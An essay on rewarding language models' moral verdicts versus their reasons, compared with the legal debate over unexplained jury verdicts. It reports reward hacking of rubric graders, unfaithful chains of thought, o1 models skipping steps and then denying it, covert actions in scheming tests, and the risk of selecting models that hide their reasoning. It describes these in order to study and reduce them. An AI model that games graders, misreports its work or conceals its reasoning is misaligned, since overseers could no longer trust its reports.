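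They also compared two ways of expanding a short list of rules. One added the reasons for each rule, and the other added more detailed rules of about the same total length. Both reduced bad behavior, but reasons did more to stop a model from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this behavior fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules. The improvement from extra rules gives some hope to anyone who wants to rely on verdicts and is willing to collect many more of them.

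Not every attempt of this kind has worked. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, on realistic tests of conversation and agent work, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Effects on tests that resembled the documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. The documents came from another research group, and OpenAI remains hopeful about other versions. Results may differ between studies because some documents explain principles while others mostly describe conduct, but nobody has compared the two directly.

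Anthropic's researchers have since sounded less confident. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. As models become able to work out more this way, their verdicts can depend less on the reasons they write down.

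## Whether rewarding reasons improves reasoning or only its appearance

Anyone who grades a model's reasons sees only text, so rewarding reasons may just teach the model to write text that reads well. This can go wrong in three ways:

- **The reasons please the grader without being good.** The sympathetic remark about Dana's child would be an example.
- **The reasons do not produce the verdict.** The chain of thought is then unfaithful, however careful it looks.
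- **The reasons copy the grader's moral outlook.** If the grader is a utilitarian, a model might learn never to mention that Dana gave her word.

### Reasons that please the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI grader's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias in the scores comes from features such as length, flattery and assurances that the answer is good. Noise tends to average out over many answers, and a bias that raises every score in a GRPO group equally is harmless because the program subtracts the group's mean. Bias does damage when it favors features that only some of the group's answers have, because training then makes those features more common.

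AI graders have many such biases. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which they favored eloquent but less accurate answers, as well as models from their own family. Human graders may not be much more reliable. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) mentions a study in which people rated language models' advice on real dilemmas above that of professional ethicists, but the advice may have been better or only better written.

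The clearest measurements come from medicine and science. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on rubric scores from either a weak or a strong AI grader. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria for which the small model had just gained credit. With the weak grader, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

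Most of the graders' mistakes were simple ones, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, assuming that it had made a point it never stated, or accepting a loosely related remark. A lenient grader might decide that the careless chain about Dana "considers how the silence affected her colleagues" because it mentions people who let others down.

The problem remained even with a better grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the same model before training. The three leading models chose the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something. Moral rubrics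 could easily have the same weakness, because a rubric writer can easily add "treats the fever as a reason to miss the shift" but can't list every false accusation a model might make against Dana.

A model may also be able to earn much more rubric reward without learning anything about ethics. Zhu and Lazar asked models to list what a good analysis of each *MoReBench* case should cover. The lists from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, captured 83% of what the human rubrics contained, but its ordinary answers scored only 58%. Zhang and colleagues trained a model of the same name and size on rubric scores, and part of its gain may have come from mentioning more of the considerations it could already list. That is an improvement, but a smaller one than learning to weigh them.

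Zongqi Wang and colleagues found cruder forms of reward gaming when they trained AI judges to write critiques. They first rewarded a judge for the share of human arguments it found, and it learned to produce far too many arguments. They then switched to the F1 score, which also penalizes arguments that match no human argument. After long training, the judge began repeating the same critique, and its reward for critiques rose while its picks got worse. They had to tell the grader to check for repetition first.

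*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the criteria for reward keep changing. Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The method helped a little, raising a stronger grader's scores on new questions by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

### How accurately AI graders judge critiques

Zongqi Wang and colleagues also tested graders directly. They labeled 49 critiques as correct or flawed, then asked three models to do the same. In one version, the model judged each critique unaided. In another, it picked out the main arguments in the critique and in a human critique of the same responses, and the F1 score between the two sets of arguments determined the label.

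| Grader | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy when comparing main points with a human critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

For Gemini, the difference is nine critiques out of 49, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers may also have had the human critiques in mind when they labeled the others, which would favor the comparison. Still, all three graders improved. Without help, the weakest did worse than chance, perhaps because it approved nearly all the critiques and most were flawed.

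A developer who rewards moral reasoning should therefore give the grader a human explanation to compare it with. Such explanations are expensive. The team used a model to predict grades without them, but it became less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training, unless the team kept retraining it. A second verifier can also make grades more accurate. DeepSeek used one to check whether the first verifier's criticisms of a proof were real, but it would be harder to tell which criticisms are real in ethics.

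### Reasons that do not produce the verdict

A grader can approve of every sentence in a chain of thought that had no effect on the answer. The most obvious sign is a verdict that contradicts the reasons. Binghai Wang and colleagues saw this when they rewarded judges only for their reasons, but they report it in a brief note without figures, so it is unclear how often it happened.

Some released models have a similar problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* used psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning, which runs from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. An AI grader placed 86% of models' answers to six classic dilemmas in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people's. Most models' reasons broadly matched their choices, but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave principled reasons for choices that better fit a lower stage.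 The paper suggests that training may have rewarded principled-sounding language, but it did not test this by following a model through training.

More often the reasons fit the verdict but may not have led to it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two requirements. Reasons are sufficient if they determine the answer, and necessary if changing them would change it. If a model produces its verdict first and then a good argument for it, the reasons can be sufficient but are not necessary. A grader who reads only the finished text can check sufficiency at most.

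Researchers often test faithfulness by inserting a hint about the answer into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the chains of thought of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason have mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time, although these models are more faithful than others. Moral questions often contain such hints, such as a remark that everyone at work is furious with Dana.

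Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning chain. This fits what Yu and colleagues found, and it suggests that reasoning is less likely to be faithful on everyday moral questions that a model can answer straight away.

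Even when a model decides early, the reasons it writes afterward may still affect its final verdict. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied fact-checking by a diffusion model, which can fill in a text in any order. When the researchers fixed a false verdict in place and had the model write the justification around it, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the true one in 44% of cases. In normal use, the model settled on a verdict within its first few steps, yet its final verdict depended heavily on the quality of the justification it then wrote.

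For moral questions, the best evidence comes from comparing the reasons models give before a verdict with those they give after it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They asked each model either to reason before deciding or to decide first and then explain. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, eight about outcomes (such as saving more lives) and eight about duties (such as treating everyone equally).

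| | Reasons first | Decision first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of reasons about outcomes minus share about duties | 5 points | 23 points |
| How often models saved the larger group (1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

When models chose before explaining, their explanations referred more to outcomes, but their choices saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suggest that these models chose whom to save based on learned associations, such as doctors being valuable, and then cited benefits to justify the choice, as people sometimes justify a judgment after making it.

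Reasons that models gave before deciding were also more strongly correlated with how often the models saved the larger group than reasons given afterward. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasons are more faithful, but acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. The correlations are across whole models, so they don't show whether a particular reason led to a particular decision. Changing whether models gave their reasons before or after deciding also changed the decisions, so the two sets of reasons are partly about different choices.

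Even real deliberation may not make verdicts reliable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that explicit reasoning did little to stop models from changing their verdicts when the wording changed.

### Reasons that copy the grader's outlook

Graders favor some moral values over others. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) cites research finding that GPT models lean toward the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. If such a model grades reasons, it may mark down arguments based on family duty that people elsewhere would find compelling, and the trained model will learn to leave them out.

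Comparing a model's reasons with a human's makes the grader harder to fool, but can make this problem worse. Suppose the reference explanation says that Dana's silence was wrong because it left her colleagues short-staffed. If a model instead reasons that it was wrong because only the colleague could release her from her promise, its reasons would not match the reference and would get no reward. Zongqi Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their human critiques may not suit populations with different preferences.

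Even expert references leave out a lot. Zhu and Lazar had 11 models write rubrics for 100 *MoReBench* cases, chosen because the human rubrics seemed especially rich in points the models had missed. Even so, the human rubrics omitted more than twice as many of the models' points as the models' rubrics omitted of theirs. An AI judge helped decide what counted as missing, and a longer list is not necessarily a better one. But a model trained on the human rubrics would get no reward for those extra points, however good they were. Credit also depended on wording, since the same answer was less likely to get it under a human criterion than under a model's criterion that made the same moral point.

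A developer could reduce this bias by collecting explanations from people with different moral views and giving credit for the closest match. That would cost more, and someone would still have to choose the people.

### Paying for reasons only when the verdict is right

Both Alibaba teams tried to keep reasons tied to verdicts by rewarding reasons only when the verdict matched the label. Zongqi Wang and colleagues added the two rewards together, so a right verdict earned

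1 + λq

Here q is 1 if the critique matched the human one well enough to earn the bonus and 0 otherwise, and λ, from 0 to 1, sets the size of the bonus. A wrong verdict earned 0, and an answer in an invalid format earned −1.

Binghai Wang and colleagues multiplied them instead:

reward = v × (sum of P(k) over the matched reasons) / (number of human reasons)

Here v is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, k is the position of a matched reason on the judge's list, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. A right verdict with no matching reasons therefore gets no reward.

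To compare these rewards, suppose a grader gives the careful chains about Dana full marks for their reasons and the careless ones none, and λ is 0.5. The advantages in her group of eight would be:

| Answer | Number | Verdict only | Added | Multiplied | Reasons only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, "wrong" | 3 | +0.58 | +0.96 | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| Careless, "wrong" | 3 | +0.58 | +0.11 | −0.77 | −1.00 |
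| Careful, "not wrong" | 1 | −1.73 | −1.61 | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| Careless, "not wrong" | 1 | −1.73 | −1.61 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

Adding the rewards still slightly encourages careless answers that match the label, while multiplying them discourages those answers. But both methods discourage the careful answer that forgives Dana, and multiplying discourages it as much as the careless ones. Only the reward in the last column doesn't discourage it, but that kind of reward led judges to contradict themselves.

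Zongqi Wang and colleagues justified withholding the bonus from wrong picks on the grounds that wrong picks nearly always had flawed critiques. That may be true when one response is clearly better, but it is false for any moral question on which reasonable people disagree. This remedy therefore suits only questions with a settled answer.

The evidence for withholding the bonus from wrong picks is also weak. When the team gave it for wrong picks too, critique quality stalled or fell late in training. But average accuracy over all seven benchmarks fell only from 63.4% to 62.8%, and accuracy rose on two of them. The gains in the Alibaba experiments therefore seem to come mostly from rewarding reasons at all, rather than from limiting that reward to correct picks.

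Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons does not ensure that the reasons produce the verdict. A model can guess the verdict label before reasoning about the case, then write the reasons that graders expect and receive the full reward.

### Grading a written opinion

Rewarding a model for what its chain of thought contains can make the chain less informative about what the model is doing. A developer can avoid this by having the model reason privately and then write a short opinion explaining its verdict, and by grading only the opinion.

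OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method close to this, which the company used to teach its o-series models when to refuse a request. It had three steps:

1. OpenAI gave a model its safety policies along with various requests, and the model wrote chains of thought that referred to the policies.
2. After filtering the results, OpenAI removed the policies from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the chains and answers, so that it learned to recall the policies and reason about them.
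3. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards from a second model that could see the policies.

According to Halstead and Westover, the second model could not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, also says this model scored the responses. So OpenAI taught the reasoning by example, then rewarded only the final responses.

OpenAI reported that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on safety tests and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that a version of the method aimed at reducing deception cut the rate of covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models may have become better at recognizing tests. These results are encouraging, but they measure conduct, not the quality of the reasoning, and they don't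 separate the effect of the worked examples from that of the rewards.

But a grader who can't see the reasoning can't tell whether the opinion describes it honestly. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI models to run a program by hand without skipping any steps, then say whether they had complied. The models often skipped steps and denied it. Halstead and Westover argue that this kind of training can reward lying about the reasoning, because a false assurance would look better to a grader than admitting the skipped steps.

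They then compared o1 with o1-preview, which they say did not go through the reinforcement learning stage. By their counts for five versions of the request, o1-preview lied in about 40% of its answers and o1 in 82%. They give 6.7% and 27% in the text without explaining the difference. The two models may have differed in other ways, and the request was unusual because it could involve thousands of steps. But a model judging Dana could just as easily write that it had considered her side carefully when it had not.

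A developer could check for this by comparing a sample of opinions with the private reasoning behind them, without using the comparison as a reward.

### Changing a fact that the reasons cite

The most direct way to find out whether a reason matters is to change the fact it cites. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes such a test. A program rewrites the question to change the factors cited as decisive in the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the model's answers to both versions match what its reasoning implies. The paper notes that developers could also use this test as a training objective.

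Dana's phone call at six is a change of this kind. If the reason given in a chain for condemning her is that she told no one, but the verdict stays the same in the version where she phones, her silence was probably not the real reason. Developers would need several answers to each version, because models sometimes give different verdicts on the same question.

The test is harder to apply when a chain gives more than one reason. If the model says that Dana had no excuse and also told no one, and that either would have been enough to condemn her, a phone call should not change the verdict. A grader is therefore needed again to work out what the chain implies. That question is narrower than whether the reasoning is good, so the grader's own moral views should matter less.

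This test catches reasons that do not produce the verdict, but it does not catch bad reasons that do. Ron, who thinks killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish, would pass because his verdict does depend on whether the victim is Jewish. Rewarding models for passing might also favor simple reasons, since a model can more easily keep its verdicts consistent with "wrong because she told no one" than with an argument that weighs the fever, the promise and the silence.

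## The legal dispute over jury verdicts without reasons

Lawyers were arguing about whether people who decide cases should give reasons long before anyone trained a language model. In most American criminal trials, a jury hears the evidence, discusses it in private and announces only that the defendant is guilty or not guilty. This is a general verdict. Burd and Hans (2018), in *Reasoned Verdicts*, describe several alternatives:

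- In a special verdict, the jury answers written questions about the facts, and the judge works out the verdict from the answers.
- In a general verdict with written questions, the jury decides on guilt and also answers questions about the facts.
- In a reasoned verdict, the jury decides on guilt and explains which evidence persuaded it.

If Dana were on trial for her silence, a jury giving a general verdict would say only "guilty". In a special verdict, the jury might find that her child had a fever, that she could have sent a message and that she didn't. The judge would then decide whether those facts made her guilty. In a reasoned verdict, the jurors would also have to explain why they thought she could have sent a message.

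Judges who sit without a jury often have to write a reasoned judgment. Csere writes in *Reasoned Criminal Verdicts in the Netherlands and Spain* that judges in the Netherlands, which has no juries, must explain each verdict in writing and address the main arguments on both sides.

### Why common-law juries keep their reasons secret

Coen and Doak (2017), in *Embedding Explained Jury Verdicts in the English Criminal Trial*, found no single origin for the practice of giving verdicts without reasons. The earliest English jurors knew the facts of a case personally, so people accepted their word. Some people believed that God guided the verdict, and others thought that jurors get a feel for a case that they can't put into words.

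Juries still give verdicts without reasons because their deliberations are secret. In England and Wales, it is a crime to reveal what jurors said while deliberating. In a 1922 case, Lord Justice Atkin explained that secrecy protects jurors from pressure to account for their verdict. Lord Devlin, a later judge, compared the jury to an oracle that is not allowed to be ambiguous.

But English juries have sometimes given more than a verdict. Until the eighteenth century, judges occasionally asked them for their reasons, especially when they disagreed with the result. Juries could also return special verdicts, which set out the facts they had found, as in the 1884 trial of two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy for food. Or they could add a comment to their verdict. In 1999, a jury convicted the Earl of Hardwicke of supplying cocaine to an undercover reporter, but told the judge that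 it would have acquitted him if the law had allowed. The guilty verdict alone would have hidden that part of the jurors' moral judgment. The judge suspended his sentence.

### The case for giving reasons

Lippke (2009), in *The Case for Reasoned Criminal Trial Verdicts*, argues that reasons would let defendants check that the court had respected their procedural rights. Lippke also sees giving reasons as a condition of using political power legitimately and as part of treating each person with equal concern and respect. On this view, even a plainly guilty defendant deserves an explanation.

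Coen and Doak add that juries are unusual in English law because they decide guilt in the most serious cases without giving reasons. Police must give reasons for an arrest, courts for refusing bail, and magistrates, who handle less serious cases, for convicting.

Jury verdicts are hard to appeal because juries don't give reasons. If a jury convicts on one charge and acquits on a similar one, the English Court of Appeal will usually let the conviction stand if it can think of a rational line of reasoning that would lead to both verdicts, whether or not the jurors followed it. Many different sets of reasons would fit the same verdicts, so the court, like a developer who sees only a model's verdicts, can't tell which reasons produced them.

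Giving reasons may also make decision-makers more careful. Burd and Hans cite Mar Jimeno-Bulnes, who thinks that having to explain a verdict forces jurors to reflect more carefully. They also cite Doron Menashe, who thinks that judges are more likely to catch their own mistakes when they write out a detailed analysis.

### The case against

Burd and Hans are skeptical of requiring juries to give reasons, partly because they worry about the jury's independence. Jurors have no legal training, so they often need a lawyer's help to write reasons that meet the legal standard, and the lawyer may influence them. When a judge overturns a verdict because the reasons are inadequate, the judge's opinion replaces the jury's.

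Not having to give reasons also lets jurors acquit someone who broke a law they consider unjust. Some people see this as protection against the state, but Coen and Doak see it as illegitimate. Under their proposal, reasons showing that the jury had disregarded the law would be grounds for appeal.

Jurors can also agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it, as judges do in the doctrinal paradox. Some may vote for manslaughter because they think the killer lost control, and others because they think he never meant to cause serious harm. Solicitors Journal's *Quixotic endeavours* raises the question of whether jurors who had to give reasons would give them individually or as a group. They might never reach a verdict if they had to agree on every point, but without that requirement, the published reasons might not be the ones most of them held.

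Other objections to requiring reasons concern outside pressure on jurors. Ireland argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the secrecy of deliberations was closely linked to the absence of reasons, and cited an earlier ruling that secrecy helps jurors speak frankly. Jurors who expect lawyers to scrutinize their reasons may also choose the explanation that is easiest to defend.

Finally, jurors may decide first and find reasons later. Burd and Hans review psychological research suggesting that people often do this, and conclude that requiring reasons may do little or nothing to improve decisions. But in 2018 they knew of no study that directly compared general, special and reasoned verdicts. They recommended keeping general verdicts until research showed that requiring reasons had largely positive effects.

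Lord Mansfield's advice to the colonial governor, who had to act as a judge without legal training, rested on a similar doubt. Mansfield is said to have told him that his decisions would probably be right but his reasons would certainly be wrong.

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer identified another drawback of explaining a decision. A reason is usually more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits a person to treating other cases the same way. If a judge condemns Dana "because she told no one", the judge has also taken a position on everyone else who misses a shift without telling anyone, including someone who was unconscious in hospital. A judge who gives no reason is freer to decide the next case on its merits.

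### What Richard Taxquet could not find out

The leading European case began with the murder of the Belgian politician André Cools. In 2004, after a trial lasting more than two months, a jury convicted Richard Taxquet of the murder and of trying to murder Cools's partner. The judge had put 32 questions to the jury about eight defendants. Four were about whether Taxquet was guilty of each crime and whether each was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four, and he received 20 years in prison.

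These answers revealed very little. The question about the murder covered anyone who had carried it out, given essential help, or incited it through gifts, threats, speeches or writing. Nobody could tell which of these the jurors believed Taxquet had done, whether they all believed the same thing, or whether they had relied on information from an anonymous informer whom Taxquet had never been able to question.

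In January 2009, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the trial had been unfair and that courts should give precise reasons for each of a jury's answers. According to ECHR Blog (2009), a Belgian judge paused at least one jury trial, though it resumed the next day. Belgium asked the court's Grand Chamber to review the ruling, and Britain, Ireland and France joined the case to defend their own systems.

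The Grand Chamber also ruled for Taxquet in November 2010, but on narrower grounds. It held that jurors do not have to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict, as a protection against arbitrary decisions (the legal website lagen.nu reproduces the judgment). Safeguards that can make up for the lack of reasons include guidance from the judge on the law or the evidence, precise questions to the jury, and a right of appeal.

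The court contrasted the four questions the jury was asked about Taxquet with the 768 that a French jury had answered in the trial of Maurice Papon. The Papon questions were precise enough to show the basis for the verdict. The questions about Taxquet were brief and worded identically for every defendant, and he had no ordinary right of appeal.

Coen and Doak object that a judge's guidance shows what jurors were supposed to consider but can't show why they reached their verdict, because they may have ignored it. Other lawyers worried that the court had gone too far. One thought some of the Grand Chamber's remarks could threaten the common-law jury, according to an article abstract posted on ECHR Blog (2011).

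The test has proved hard to apply. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the Grand Chamber held that the safeguards were enough for the defendant to understand why a jury had found her guilty. The dissenting judges thought that the failure to give reasons for the jury's decision on her guilt and criminal responsibility violated the principles in *Taxquet*.

### How Spain, Belgium and France require reasons

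Countries that require reasons usually involve a legal professional in writing them. Burd and Hans described the arrangements in 2018:

| Country | Who decides on guilt | Who writes the reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | Nine jurors | The jurors, with help from the clerk of the court if they ask |
| Belgium | Twelve jurors | The jurors and three judges, after the jurors have decided |
| France | Three judges and six jurors together | The presiding judge |

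Spanish jurors vote on a list of facts. They need seven votes to accept a fact that counts against the defendant but only five to accept one in the defendant's favor. They then give a verdict and briefly explain which evidence persuaded them. In one case, the jury rejected the claim that a stabbing was an accident because of the number and type of wounds, and because the defendant was much bigger than the victim and could have overpowered him without a knife. In another case, the jury gave only "witnesses" as its reason for acquitting.

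Spanish judges disagree about how fully a jury must explain its verdict. The strictest want a detailed account of how the jury reached its decision, while the most lenient accept a general reference to the evidence. Others ask jurors to list the evidence they relied on, and these judges then supply the legal reasoning. Both the trial judge and a regional court on appeal can reject a poorly reasoned verdict. The same explanation might therefore satisfy one judge and not another, much as two graders can score the same chain of thought differently.

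Since January 2010, Belgian law has required a statement of the main reasons for a jury's verdict. The jurors deliberate alone, and the judges then join them to write the reasons. The judges can set the verdict aside if they conclude that the jurors made a mistake about the evidence or the law. This procedure gives defendants an explanation they can challenge, but the reasons are written after the decision, with judges who did not hear the discussion, so they may not be the ones that led to the verdict. Defendants tried under the old rules continued to win cases at the European court in Strasbourg. The Brussels Times' *3 sentences for Belgium after failing to motivate verdicts* reports three such rulings on one day.

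France had told the Grand Chamber that jurors should decide by personal conviction, and that its parliament had never adopted proposals to make them give reasons. But in 2011 France began requiring reasons. French judges and jurors deliberate together, so the judge who writes the reasons has heard the discussion. But that judge also votes and may have swayed the jurors.

As a compromise for England, Coen and Doak suggest that a trained layperson sit with the jury, keep the discussion orderly and write up the jury's reasons, but have no part in deciding the case. This would keep judges out of the jury room, and the person explaining the verdict would have heard the jurors reach it.

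### Where England stands in 2026

English juries still return general verdicts, though judges increasingly give them a written series of questions that leads to a verdict. Judges do not normally collect the answers, so the questions may help jurors reason without revealing how they reached their verdict.

The recent dispute was more about delay than about reasons. Almost 81,000 cases were waiting. Following a review by the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson, the government had planned to replace juries with judges sitting alone in many Crown Court trials where the likely sentence was three years or less, Scottish Legal News reported in *England: Plans for juryless trials abandoned after backlash*. Jackson's *Unbecoming Jurors and Unreasoned Verdicts* recounts that an earlier review by Lord Justice Auld had listed a "fully reasoned judgment" among the advantages of trial by judge alone.

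The government dropped most of the plan in October 2026. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), judges will sit alone only in long, technical fraud and financial cases. Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* reports that a parliamentary committee had wanted firmer evidence that judge-only trials would save time.

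Other parts of the bill could still increase the number of convictions that come with reasons. The government wants to raise the maximum sentence magistrates can impose from 12 to 18 months, and to stop defendants from insisting on a jury when either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court could hear their case. If Parliament agrees, magistrates, who have to give reasons when they convict, will probably handle more cases.

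### How a model in training differs from a jury

When training rewards only the verdict, a model's chain of thought resembles a jury's secret deliberation in that it may shape the verdict, but nobody evaluates it. Grading the chain of thought is more like an appeal court reviewing a reasoned judgment.

The comparison between a jury and a model fails because every reward changes the model, and it carries those changes into every later case. A jury decides only one case, its members aren't paid more for returning the expected verdict, and the next jury doesn't inherit their way of thinking.

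This undermines Mansfield's advice as a defense of leaving reasons ungraded. The governor could keep bad reasons for a good decision to himself, where they would do little harm. But a developer who rewards only a model's verdict also reinforces the reasons given with it, including the false first sentence of the careless chain about Dana. Mansfield's other point still holds, since graders may recognize a good verdict more reliably than a good reason.

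Schauer's point applies to a model more than to a jury. A jury will never decide another case, so a general reason commits it to very little. A model may advise millions of people, and what it learns from Dana's case could affect its advice to someone who was unconscious in hospital. Refusing to state a reason would not prevent this, because training can teach the model a general rule that nobody wrote down. Developers therefore have more need than courts to find out what the rule is.

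The argument from independence counts against verdict-only reward. Jurors are independent partly because they can return a verdict the judge dislikes without being punished for it, whereas verdict-only reward penalizes a model for giving a verdict other than the expected one. It is more like a court that keeps the jurors who agree with the judge, dismisses the rest, and recruits replacements who think like those it kept, which few defenders of the jury would want.

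Trust in juries also depends on conditions that a model in training may not meet. Jurors learned right from wrong long before the trial, and they have to persuade one another. Burd and Hans cite research in which American judges agreed with most jury verdicts. Rewarding only verdicts might be sensible if a model already reasoned as well as a good jury, but training is supposed to produce that ability.

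The argument from compromise applies less strongly to training than to juries. When labelers agree that Dana was wrong but disagree about why, a verdict may be the only thing they can jointly reward. But a developer can leave the question out of the training set or accept several different reasons, while a court has to decide the case before it.

The worries about outside pressure and after-the-fact reasons are stronger in model training. A juror who expects criticism might slant one explanation, but a model rewarded for pleasing explanations gets thousands of chances to improve at writing them. An explanation that jurors composed after their verdict still has some value, because a Belgian defendant can use it as a basis for appeal. In training, rewarding such explanations could teach the model to rationalize.

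Developers can also record a model's deliberations, an option that courts have mostly rejected for juries. Coen and Doak oppose recording because jurors would speak less freely if they knew someone might be listening. A developer can read a model's chains of thought without using them in the reward, so that training puts no direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning. This isn't entirely safe, because a developer who keeps discarding models with suspicious reasoning and training new ones may eventually select a model that hides it. But occasional checks could reveal prejudice that doesn't show in the verdicts. American courts now allow a similar check after a trial when there is evidence that racial bias may have affected the jury's decision.

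Some arguments for giving reasons also change. The argument from respect hardly applies in training, because Dana is fictional and nobody owes her an explanation. It applies once people use the model to judge or advise someone real. The argument from appeal becomes more important, because an appeal usually corrects one verdict, while correcting a model's reasoning could improve its answers to many later questions. A mistaken correction would spread as widely, so the grader has to be reliable. The argument from discipline is that judges take more care because they know others will read what they write. Training can change a model even if it doesn't anticipate a reader, but the reward will encourage care only if the grader can recognize it.

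The approach in *Taxquet* may be the most useful to developers, because it adds to the case for labeling separate questions as well as verdicts. A program can check the answers without judging an essay. Suppose a model earned a reward only if it correctly answered three yes-or-no questions about Dana: whether she had a good reason to stay home, whether she could have sent a message, and whether anyone had released her from her promise. The careless chain would get the first question wrong. With the numbers from the earlier calculation for groups of four cases, sound reasoning would earn the reward 73% of the time and guessing 12.5%. About 71% of the rewarded answers would then be soundly reasoned, compared with 44% when the reward depends on a single verdict.

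The program could then work out the verdict from the three answers, as a judge does after a special verdict, so the verdict could not contradict them. A model could still decide first that Dana was wrong and then choose its answers to fit. Burd and Hans note that even supporters of special verdicts admit that some juries do this. The program would also need a rule for turning the answers into a verdict. Criminal law gives judges such a rule, but a developer would have to choose a moral rule, and reasonable people may disagree about it.

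## Whether people judge better when they must give reasons

Some courts require reasons partly in the hope that judges and jurors will decide more carefully. Researchers have tested this with invented cases, mostly by comparing people who have to give reasons with people who don't. The dispute over training is only about whether to grade a model's chain of thought, which the model writes either way. So these experiments can show whether writing reasons helps, but they provide less evidence about whether grading reasons would.

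### Judges who wrote their reasons first

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, gave 145 Chinese judges a case about a woman robbed by three men. She chased their motorcycle in her car and hit it, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in self-defense or gone too far and committed manslaughter. Some also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe. These details were legally irrelevant because a separate trial would deal with the bribe.

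Some judges decided at once, some wrote down their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding. The average sentences, in years, were:

| Procedure | Bribe not mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide at once | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait a minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons seems to have removed most of the bias, but the evidence is fairly weak. Each group had only about 25 judges, and the effect was of borderline statistical significance.

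The same judges also decided a theft case in which some of them learned that the thief had a previous conviction. Chinese law treats a previous conviction as grounds for a longer sentence, and learning of it added about a year to the sentence under all three procedures. So writing reasons did not simply make the judges ignore details. This is the pattern to look for when changing details of Dana's case.

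Waiting a minute worked about as well as writing reasons, which suggests that the benefit came from thinking longer. In another of Liu's experiments, judges decided less impulsively after defining a difficult legal term unrelated to the issue before them. Nobody graded the reasons in any of these experiments. Supporters of verdict-only reward can therefore accept the results, since they also want a model to think before it answers.

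### Reasons that come after the verdict

Liu compared judges who wrote their reasons before deciding a case with judges who decided first. In the case, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the man to pay more compensation than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons first were more inclined to apply the law strictly. It is debatable whether they judged better, because someone who thinks the law should show mercy in such a case would say they judged worse.

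Reasons written afterward can hide what influenced a decision. Liu describes an experiment by Spamann and colleagues in which legally irrelevant facts about a defendant affected judges' verdicts, but the judges left those facts out of their written reasons and discussed precedent and policy instead. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, likewise found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify biased decisions. Having someone else write the reasons may be even worse. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that delegating the writing, as judges often do to their clerks, reinforced bias.

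The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that a quick intuition usually produces a moral verdict and the reasons come afterward. Burd and Hans describe a study in which Haidt and his colleagues asked people about consensual incest between siblings and about a woman who cooked and ate flesh from a corpse in a research laboratory. When people said that these acts were wrong, the experimenter tried to undermine their reasons. Many could not defend their judgment and said they were dumbfounded.

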